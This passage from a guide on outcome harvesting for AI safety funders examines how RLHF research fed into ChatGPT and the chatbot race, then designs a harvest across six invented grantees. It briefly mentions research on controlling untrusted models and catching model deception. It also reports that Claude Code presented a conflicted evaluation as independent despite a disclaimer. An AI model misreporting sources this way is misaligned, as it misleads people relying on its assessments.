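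Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave safety as one reason for the research. An AI system may pursue a badly specified goal in ways its designers never wanted, and learning from human judgements could reduce that danger. But they also hoped to make AI useful for tasks whose goals are hard to specify, which "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". A harvester who classified all the later commercial use as unintended would overlook this second aim.

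*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team then used RLHF on the language model GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's answers. The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, and preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The RLHF run for the full-sized model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at the time, improving alignment was a more cost-effective way to serve OpenAI's customers than training larger models. They also wanted other developers to adopt similar techniques, and worried that nobody would if alignment made models worse at other tasks.

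ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes RLHF as a standard step after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. By 2025 developers were also using other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as rewarding a model when its code passes a test, and they often had AI models compare some of the answers. Human preference is therefore one of several training signals, and the 2022 results are a poor guide to how much today's models depend on it.

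### Two outcome statements

A harvester could record the spread of the technique like this:

Between 2022 and 2026, leading developers of language models made RLHF a standard part of training, beginning with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind contributed by scaling up the method in 2017, and OpenAI's alignment team by showing in 2022 that it made a language model more helpful to customers.

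"Leading developers" is too vague for a final version. The harvester should write one statement per company, with the date of the first model it trained this way.

A second statement would cover the commercial effect:

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. The chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Google and Microsoft stepped up their efforts to compete. OpenAI's safety researchers contributed to this by developing RLHF, which made the chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company.

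The change agent in this statement has to be the safety researchers, not OpenAI. OpenAI made ChatGPT, so ChatGPT is OpenAI's output. It can be an outcome of the safety researchers' work because colleagues with other goals decided to use their method.

### Whether the research contributed

The technical link is unusually well documented. John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the 2017 paper was the first version resembling the current method, and that OpenAI's safety team had worked on it to align models with human preferences. The safety team then applied the method to summarising text. Around the time GPT-3 finished training, Schulman "decided to jump on the bandwagon". He was describing his own decision, and OpenAI's launch post confirms that ChatGPT used the technique. Schulman also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so a harvester would want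 somebody else to substantiate that part of the account.

It is much less clear how far RLHF explains ChatGPT's success. Schulman had not expected it. About 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tried the chatbot before launch, and none "really raved about it". He thought the chatbot caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made things up slightly less. RLHF and the chat format may each have helped with both.

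Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper and later the founder of ARC, argued that the format and easy access mattered more to ChatGPT's impact than RLHF did. In the discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a critic replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That overstates RLHF's role, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a stronger model. But Christiano's claim that imitating good answers "works nearly as well" as RLHF also looks too strong. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a version trained only on examples.

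Christiano thought it was better to compare two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the older one on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and the newer one with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest. However, both models learned from human feedback, and one commenter pointed out that some people would call both methods RLHF. Under that definition, the comparison can't show how ChatGPT would have turned out without RLHF. A harvester would need to settle on a definition of RLHF before asking informants how much it mattered.

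### Whether chatbots would soon have come anyway

A harvester only has to show that the research contributed to the change. A foundation deciding whether to fund similar work also needs to know how much sooner the change came because of that research.

There is decent evidence that something like ChatGPT was on its way. Google had already built two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, by repeatedly having people edit the model's answers and training it on the edited answers. He added that this would have taken real work. Christiano thought that developers would have adopted RLHF, or something as good, once it mattered commercially.

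The critic replied that no other capabilities-focused AI lab had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. DeepMind had also trained models with RLHF by then, but its staff had helped to develop the method. The critic put that gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens the critic's case. Still, rivals may have held back because they saw little demand for chatbots, a view that ChatGPT changed.

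Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically in early 2023, which provided a possible test. The critic took it as an example of what happens when a company launches a chatbot without RLHF. But the critic was an outsider guessing at how Sydney had been trained, and another commenter on the forum thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Microsoft's engineers would be much better able to settle this than the commenters.

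Another commenter argued to Christiano that the research achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but the point about timing applies to the harm as well. If the research brought RLHF forward by two years, its developers are responsible for both the benefits and the harms of having it two years earlier. They can't take full credit for safer models while dismissing the commercial race as inevitable. The benefits and harms needn't be equal, though, because safety researchers could study RLHF from 2017, while most of the race came after 2022.

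### Whether it was good

Christiano defends developing RLHF by arguing that researchers have to build simple solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training AI on human evaluations was too expensive to be practical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. Showing that it worked let people study those failures and try more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano didn't claim that all work on RLHF is good for safety, and thought researchers should have to show that each project addresses an important failure.

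In a footnote added to his post much later, Christiano guessed that his own part in OpenAI's work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The critic thought ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but largely accepted it when the critic explained that it was out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2–5%.

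| Estimate (all guesses) | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Christiano, on Christiano's own work from 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, on the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic, on ChatGPT's effects | 8–16 weeks |

If half of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF, the critic's figure for the technique is four to eight weeks, so the two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. The critic also worried about effects that are hard to express in weeks, including Google and Microsoft racing each other and then resisting regulation. Both sides guessed at ChatGPT's effect within months of its launch, before most of the spending boom that followed.

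The safety researchers may also have accelerated AI by helping to scale up language models. In a published conversation among Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, appears to confirm that OpenAI scaled up its language models partly to make them capable enough for RLHF. Christiano thought the strongest argument against the group's work was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all. A harvester who traced only the technique would miss this effect, which could be the larger one.

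Critics also disagree about what went wrong. *What just happened?*, an essay on this history, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of alignment research towards making AI more capable. Its author considers this a problem despite not being confident that faster progress was bad for the world. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient by a critic more concerned with present harms than with extinction, complains that alignment researchers are really solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

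RLHF's developers acknowledge that its safety benefit has limits. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and later led OpenAI's alignment team, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that RLHF was how developers aligned language models, but that it would not scale. People who expect better methods to grow out of RLHF can call it a useful first step, while others will see it mainly as a way to make a better product.

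The harvester should therefore record in the outcome statement that the outcome's significance is disputed, and name who holds each view. A substantiator such as Schulman can confirm that the ChatGPT team used the safety team's method, but has no special authority on whether the world is better off for it.

RLHF also had side effects on the models. OpenAI's contractors preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, which made ChatGPT wordy. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. These flaws are easy to verify, but they aren't outcomes, because no person or institution has changed. A harvester would have to find someone who acted differently because of them, such as a company that used the model to write abuse.

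### Why a safety group's harvest might leave out ChatGPT

If a safety group had commissioned a harvest of its work on RLHF, its staff would probably have offered the first statement, since they wanted developers to adopt the technique. They might not have offered the second, for several reasons.

Wilson-Grau and Britt say that an outcome must be "relevant" to the change agent's goal. Read literally, this rule excludes a commercial race that the group never wanted. But they also ask for negative outcomes, which they define as changes that "detract from, undermine, or obstruct a desirable result". The two instructions are consistent only if "relevant" also covers steps away from the goal, and a harvester should tell informants so.

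The timing of a harvest also matters. One covering 2017 to 2020 would have ended before ChatGPT existed. One that started in 2023 would need to find former staff, including Christiano, who left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and someone would have to think to ask about a paper from 2017.

Wilson-Grau and Britt expect change agents to forget harm or fail to record it, but Christiano discussed the possible harm at length in public. Christiano thought it was small and that the benefits outweighed it, so if asked to list "negative outcomes", Christiano might sincerely have listed none. The guide's sample questionnaire doesn't include that request. Its questions cover who changed, what they changed and how the organisation helped.

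It would be better to ask about uses first and leave the judgement until later:

1. Who has used your research for something you weren't trying to achieve, and what did they do?
2. Which products or companies would be noticeably worse off without it?
3. Did anyone warn you about this use beforehand, and how did you respond?
4. What would your harshest critic say changed because of your work?

The third question would probably have been useful here. The critic in the forum debate said they had argued for two years that RLHF was removing obstacles to selling AI, and some of those arguments were in writing. If the records survive, they would show whether the commercial effect was unforeseen or foreseen but unwanted.

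The harvester should also interview people outside the safety group. ChatGPT's product team could say whether it had tested a version without RLHF and how users reacted. Managers at Google could compare their plans and budgets for chatbots before and after November 2022. Critics are good at suggesting outcomes the group has left out, but like the group, they have a stake in the answer, so they shouldn't be the only people to confirm those outcomes.

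### How to read a harvest that reports only successes

Wilson-Grau and Britt warn informants that a harvest with only successes looks either untrustworthy or too cautious. The warning is sensible because it gives staff who fear for their funding a reason to mention bad outcomes.

The rule is less reliable for readers, because a harvest can lack negative outcomes for other reasons, such as being small. If each outcome independently has a 10% chance of being negative, an honestly reported harvest of ten will contain no negative outcomes 35% of the time, and a harvest of 40 about 1.5% of the time. Readers therefore have much more reason to be suspicious when the harvest is large.

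A harvest can also find no negative outcomes because the harvester asked the wrong people or stopped too early. An RLHF harvest in 2020 could have honestly reported none. Concluding from this that the researchers had taken too few risks would have been wrong, since they were working on a technique that would later help set off a commercial race.

A group can also easily satisfy the rule without admitting any harm, by reporting that a government ignored its paper or that a company loosened a safety commitment the group had supported. The ignored paper is a failed attempt rather than a negative outcome, because nothing changed. The loosened commitment is a negative outcome, but somebody else may have caused it. A funder can't learn from either report whether the group's own successes had bad effects.

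Funders also should not always want more risk-taking. A campaign group that tries a bold strategy and fails mostly wastes its own money, whereas researchers who speed up a dangerous technology put everyone else at risk. For AI safety work, a reader could learn more from a list of the people the harvester asked about harm, with their answers, than from the number of failures in the report.

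## Planning a harvest across several AI safety organisations

Funders are probably the most likely to commission a harvest of AI safety work. They usually support several groups that try to influence the same few companies and officials, so a design for one group at a time would miss a lot. The design below covers six groups funded by one foundation. The foundation, the groups and most of the figures are invented. The procedures address weaknesses in the published harvests.

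### The decision and the questions

The foundation must decide by May 2027 whether to renew six grants worth $4 million in total. Three groups do technical research. One tests models for dangerous abilities, one builds tools for examining what happens inside a model, and one studies how to use a model safely without fully trusting it. The other three work on policy by drafting bills, advising on technical standards and briefing officials. For each group, the foundation can renew the grant, renew it with a different plan, or let it end.

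Three questions would help with that decision:

1. What have AI companies, governments and other researchers done differently since July 2024 that the groups plausibly influenced, for better or worse?
2. Which of the changes that the groups hoped for haven't happened, and why?
3. What did the foundation's support let each group do that it couldn't otherwise have done?

The third question is separate because confirming that a group influenced a change is weak evidence that its funder did, as with Oxfam Novib. The World Bank's *Outcome-Based Learning Field Guide* (2014) asks for a description of contribution beyond financial support, so the foundation should also list any introductions or advice it gave.

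The harvest covers changes made between July 2024 and December 2026, regardless of when the groups contributed to them. The social actors are eight AI companies; lawmakers and agencies in the US, Britain and the EU; and research teams outside the six groups. Leaving out these research teams would be unfair to the technical groups, because other researchers are often the first to use their work.

The World Bank's guide suggests that a two- or three-year programme might report 20 to 30 outcomes. If each of the six groups reported that many, the harvester would have 120 to 180 statements, more than the foundation could check or would want to read. Treating the six grants as one programme makes more sense. Each group first lists every outcome it knows of in a sentence or two, and the harvester develops about 30 of them in full. These should include every outcome that could affect a renewal, plus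 a random selection of the rest.

### A fixed set of documents

Before reading the groups' own reports, the harvester should list the public documents to search. The list might contain 120 documents: every version of the eight companies' safety frameworks, the safety report for each major model, and the main laws, bills and official guidance. The harvester then searches them all for the groups' names, publications and distinctive phrases. This gives a group with poor records the same chance of appearing as one with a full-time press officer.

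Searching separately also gives a rough estimate of how many outcomes the harvest has missed. Say the groups list 36 outcomes and the documents contain 20, including 12 that the groups listed. The groups listed 60% of the outcomes in the documents. If they listed the same share of all outcomes, there are about 60 in total. The two searches together found 44, so about 16 are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. The estimate is probably too low, because the groups seem more likely to know about changes that appear in public documents.

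Some changes leave no public trace. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, says its tool Docent is widely used. Anthropic mentioned using Docent in its safety report for Claude 4, but no report on a flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI has mentioned Transluce's tools since, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. The companies may have stopped using the tool or just stopped mentioning it, so a harvester would have to ask their engineers.

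A language model could do much of the searching, but somebody should check what it leaves out. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested several models on extracting data from published studies. What the models extracted was mostly right, but they consistently omitted important information. Task-specific prompts improved the share they found by up to 15%. The harvester should read a random 20 of the 120 documents in full and publish how many relevant passages the model missed.

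### Plans that came to nothing

The harvester can list the goals in each group's original grant proposal, perhaps four per group, and mark each one as achieved with the group's help, achieved for other reasons, not achieved or reversed. The World Bank's guide also recommends recording setbacks and expected outcomes that did not happen. Causal Map proposes a similar check, in which software sorts the finished outcomes by goal so that a goal with no outcomes appears as an empty cell. Causal Map had not tried this when it published the proposal.

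The results should include all six groups, even if the harvester finds nothing for one of them. They should also include any group the foundation funded in 2024 that has since closed or been dropped. Otherwise the foundation would be judging its strategy only by the grantees that did well enough to ask for more money.

The list of goals is mainly useful for finding out what went wrong. If two bills failed because no legislator wanted to sponsor them, the foundation might renew the drafting group's grant on condition that it finds sponsors earlier. The foundation can't use the list to rank the groups, because a group that promised to publish a briefing will score higher than one that promised a new law.

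### Merging duplicates and choosing who checks

When two groups claim the same clause in a law, the harvester should merge their statements into one record with two contributors before counting outcomes, to avoid the double counting seen with safety frameworks. Statements belong together if they describe the same decision by the same social actor. The harvester should keep the original statements, because if the groups disagree over who approached the legislator first, it is worth asking the legislator.

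Substantiators nominated by the groups seldom disagree with them, so the harvester makes the selection. The groups can suggest names and identify who was present, but they don't see the final list. The harvester also has to look up each person's ties to the group, which can be missed even when they are disclosed. When FutureSearch asked Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, to assess a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, the agent presented an evaluation of ControlAI's campaign as independent, despite a disclaimer at the top that its authors overlapped with ControlAI's staff.

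The way the harvester follows up can also bias the answers. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially chose something other than the lowest option, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. It reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR warned that following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the results towards lower risk. It had no reason to think there had been strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Calling only the substantiators who disagree would create the same problem, so the harvester should also call some who agree.

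The foundation should then publish how many people the harvester approached and what happened, with separate counts for those who didn't reply, those who declined because of a confidentiality agreement and those who said they didn't know. If 41% didn't reply, as in the Oxfam Novib harvest, about 12 of the foundation's 30 outcomes would remain unchecked.

### What the harvest would cost

Oxfam Novib's evaluators planned an average of 11.5 hours for each grantee, according to Causal Map, and some grantees spent two to four times as long as the evaluators did. The 11.5 hours are only a rough guide because they were planned around 2010 for a client that wanted long descriptions. The other hours in the table are guesses.

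| Task | Basis | Evaluator's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the design | – | 30 |
| Drafting outcomes with the groups | 6 groups × 11.5 hours | 69 |
| Searching the fixed documents | 120 documents × 30 minutes | 60 |
| Reviewing goals that weren't met | 6 groups × 4 hours | 24 |
| Merging duplicates | – | 10 |
| Finding and interviewing substantiators | 30 outcomes × 2 people × 1.5 hours | 90 |
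| Analysis, report and meeting | – | 60 |
| Total | | 343 |

At $150 an hour, the 343 hours cost about $51,000, or 1.3% of the $4 million at stake. The document search, the review of unmet goals, the merging and the independent substantiators account for 184 of those hours. A foundation renewing $200,000 of grants shouldn't pay for all of this. It could search 20 documents and check only the two or three claims on which its decision depends. Even a small harvest should include the non-replies, since publishing them takes almost no time.

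The table doesn't include the groups' time. At the rate some of Oxfam Novib's grantees reported, each group would spend 23 to 46 hours, and the foundation should pay for that time.

### Confidentiality agreements and a small professional world

A grantee may be legally unable to describe its best outcome. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Both organisations understood informally that the review was only for confidential material, and it led to no changes in METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

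The harvester should therefore ask each group at the start which agreements bind it. If a group can't discuss an outcome, the harvester can ask the company instead, since a company is free to disclose its own decisions. Some companies will refuse, and the foundation can then treat the outcome as unknown, which is fairer to the group than recording a failure.

Very few people know why an AI company changed a release procedure, and many of them will have worked with the groups under evaluation. People also move between companies, funders and governments. The chief executive of GPAI Policy Lab, a group that FutureSearch assessed, sits on the EU's scientific panel advising on the AI Act. Such a position gives a group a better chance of influencing officials, but makes the other panel members less independent as witnesses. It would be better to record each substantiator's ties, and report the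 answers of people with and without ties separately, than to exclude everyone with a connection, which might leave nobody to ask.

The same applies to the foundation's own staff. A programme officer who used to work for one of the six groups shouldn't choose its substantiators or decide whether to renew its grant. The harvester also needs a rule for people who changed jobs. When a grantee's former employee joins a government, the appointment itself doesn't count as an outcome of the grantee's work. If that person later puts the grantee's definition into official guidance, that change can count as one.

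Groups may also lose access by claiming credit. For example, a company may stop inviting a tester that boasts of having delayed a launch. METR wrote of its 2026 pilot with four AI companies that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the process, including the offer of a "silent exit", and meant it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

For sensitive outcomes, the harvester can put the full statement in a private annex and name only the change in public. A group could exaggerate its success and say that nobody may discuss the details. The foundation should give such a claim weight only if the harvester has spoken to at least one insider whom the group didn't choose. Otherwise, it should give more weight to a modest claim supported by a document.

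### What a confidential harvest can still publish

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a useful model. METR listed the kinds of non-public evidence it had seen, such as an internal review and the questions in the staff survey, and tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its conclusions. It disclosed that Anthropic could remove sensitive material and veto publication, and that Anthropic had made no redactions. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was taking place.

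A harvester could publish a similar account:

- the questions, the period, and the names of the groups that took part;
- who chose the substantiators, and how many replied, declined or disagreed;
- the kinds of private evidence used;
- who could edit or block the text, and whether they did;
- the lessons that don't identify anyone.

Totals can reveal confidential information in such a small field. Anyone who follows the industry would recognise the company in "One company delayed a release after outside testing". The harvester may have to combine categories, for example by reporting that five of 11 private outcomes concerned testing.

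Before starting work, the harvester should negotiate the right to tell readers when something has been left out. Even this right has limits. METR acknowledged that companies had some interesting supporting details removed from its pilot report without a specific note to readers in each case. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It did not ask for their approval, but it made minor corrections in response to their comments. This arrangement would suit a foundation well. The foundation could give the six groups the same week's notice, and should itself have no power to remove an embarrassing result.

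### Why outcome counts can't rank research agendas

If the harvester finds 12 outcomes for the group that drafts bills and two for the group that examines the insides of models, that doesn't show that the first group's work is more valuable. Bills leave dated public records, while an engineer who borrows a method may never mention it. Policy groups also tend to work towards decisions due within months, whereas some technical research may only prove useful for models that don't exist yet. Outcomes also differ in importance, and one change in how companies test their models could matter more than a dozen amendments.

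Even perfect records wouldn't show whether an agenda is valuable, because that depends on whether its ideas are right, which a harvest doesn't test. NIMD, a Dutch organisation that supports democracy, ran a programme in Mali, Mozambique, Tunisia and Colombia. The programme's evaluators likewise told their client that they were assessing whether it had achieved its objectives "but not the merit or value of those changes".

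A harvest can still improve the choice by testing each group's account of how its work will matter. The group that examines models might say that company engineers will use its tools to catch deception before a release. If the harvest finds that engineers at three companies tried the tools and abandoned them because they were too slow, the foundation has learned something academic reviewers might not know. It could renew the grant with money for an engineer to make the tools faster. If the group never expected companies to use its work before 2030, the absence of outcomes is weak evidence against the work, and the foundation should rely on technical reviewers.

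The results may also show that the groups depend on each other. For example, a standards group may have succeeded because another grantee supplied the test it proposed. If the funder then dropped the testing group for having few outcomes of its own, it would harm the standards group too.

### Stating the expected outcomes in advance

Some advisers to large donors prefer to agree on the outcomes and their probabilities before the donor pays a grant. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, tried this in summer 2026 for 18 AI safety proposals. For each project, its software estimated the chance that somebody outside the organisation behind it would publicly act on the project's new work by the end of 2028. The software considered three donation sizes per proposal, making 54 scenarios, at a total cost of $57.

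FutureSearch's standard required a "costly action" by a named outsider and ruled out passing citations. But many of the specific outcomes were citations in official documents or research, which required very little of the person citing them. FutureSearch also had to leave out proposals that didn't fit the question, such as projects to raise public awareness.

The precise criteria were valuable because a harvester could use them to check the target of 250 supporters in an afternoon. ControlAI claimed more than 125 British and 30 Canadian parliamentary supporters. The forecaster counted only sitting members whom the campaign listed individually, and put the starting point at 120 to 130. ControlAI would need about four more a month to reach 250.

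FutureSearch also ran Claude Code on three of the proposals, and the two systems sometimes disagreed a great deal.

| Proposal | FutureSearch, no donation | FutureSearch, full request | Claude Code, no donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 70% | 55% |
| Transluce | 21% | 31% | 25% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 27% | 28% |

For GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to prove how an AI model was trained, Claude Code's estimate without a donation was higher than FutureSearch's estimate with $2.47 million. Claude Code had found two favourable facts that FutureSearch missed: the chief executive's place on the EU panel, and the EU starting to enforce its rules that August. FutureSearch says its forecaster beats general-purpose agents on thousands of other questions, but these forecasts won't be settled until the end of 2028. A donor shouldn't put much weight on a gap of ten points.

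The forecasts estimate what would happen without the donor, which a harvest does not. FutureSearch's probabilities add up to about six of the 18 projects reaching their outcome if this donor gave nothing, and eight or nine if the donor met every request, at a cost of about $16 million. A harvest in 2029 might find nine successes and list the donor as a contributor to each. That could be defensible and still mislead, because by these estimates most of the nine would have happened anyway.

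The totals couldn't prove that the donations worked, either. The donor's estimated effect is only 2.6 successes, and if the projects succeed or fail independently, luck alone would typically move the number of successes by about two in either direction.

Forecasts of chosen outcomes miss unplanned effects, such as the chatbot race that followed research on human feedback, so the foundation could use both forecasting and outcome harvesting. At each renewal, the group and the foundation would separately write down probabilities for three outcomes. At the end of the grant, the harvester would check whether those three had happened and then search for other outcomes.

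### Language models as harvesting tools

Powell, who works for Causal Map, and the evaluator Kornelia Rassmann tested an AI interviewer in an evaluation of KLAR!, an Austrian programme for adapting to climate change. In *From Interviews to Action*, they report that participants opened a link and answered in their own time. The AI asked follow-up questions about what had changed, why it mattered and how the programme had contributed. It also summarised the answers during the interview so that participants could see how it was recording what they said.

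According to Causal Map's *KLAR Outcome Harvesting AI pilot (DEZIM)* (2025), 19 of the 39 people invited took part. Their interviews produced 38 outcome statements, of which six (16%) met the full SMART criteria. The evaluators kept the rest as leads. People still had to check the statements, merge overlapping ones and carry out follow-up interviews. It's hard to know whether 16% is poor without results from a human interviewer for comparison, and human harvesters usually need several rounds too.

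Powell and Rassmann found the AI most useful for a first round that reaches more people. The foundation could invite all the staff of the six groups to such a round, including junior engineers, who may know of uses of their work that the directors don't. The harvester would need to plan time to analyse the extra transcripts.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle here than it was in Austria. If a tester bound by a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI types an answer into a chatbot that runs on a rival's model, they may disclose OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. The harvester could run an open-weight model on its own computers and have people conduct the most sensitive interviews.

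Heather Britt, Steve Powell and Gabriele Caldas Cabral piloted the use of AI to help with causal mapping of a harvest's results. In causal mapping, an evaluator marks each statement that one thing led to another and draws the links as a diagram. Causal Map (2025) reports that the pilot revealed connections between outcomes and identified new actors who had contributed. In a harvest across six AI safety groups, a map like this might show that most of the policy outcomes went through one official, whom the harvester should then interview. However, a link on the map only records that somebody made the claim, so drawing it adds no evidence that the claim is true.

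In the 2026 webinar, Scheers went through the harvest step by step and separated what AI can assist with from what people must do. The main points were:

| Step | AI can help to | People must |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Find patterns in past harvests | Learn what users need; set ethical rules |
| Harvesting | Transcribe interviews; suggest clearer wording | Talk to informants; decide what counts as an outcome |
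| Substantiation | Compare sources; flag gaps | Judge the witnesses and the strength of the evidence |
| Analysis | Sort outcomes; count them | Decide what the patterns mean |
| Use | Draft summaries for different readers | Lead the discussion; deal with the politics |

Scheers worries about faulty software and careless users, especially evaluators who use AI to avoid talking to people. Causal Map also wants people to keep control of the harvest, although it sells software to evaluators. It argues that people who were present know what is missing from a set of outcomes, and that substantiation requires a person to go on the record.

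An AI model asked to make a vague statement more specific may invent a date. In the KLAR! pilot, the evaluators tried to prevent this by requiring short quotations with page references and having the AI point out missing information. The foundation's harvester should do the same and delete any detail without a source.

Causal Map also raises the question of whose time the software saves. Faster drafting would mostly reduce the evaluator's 69 hours with the six groups. The groups' staff would still have to remember what happened, find the emails and argue about the wording.
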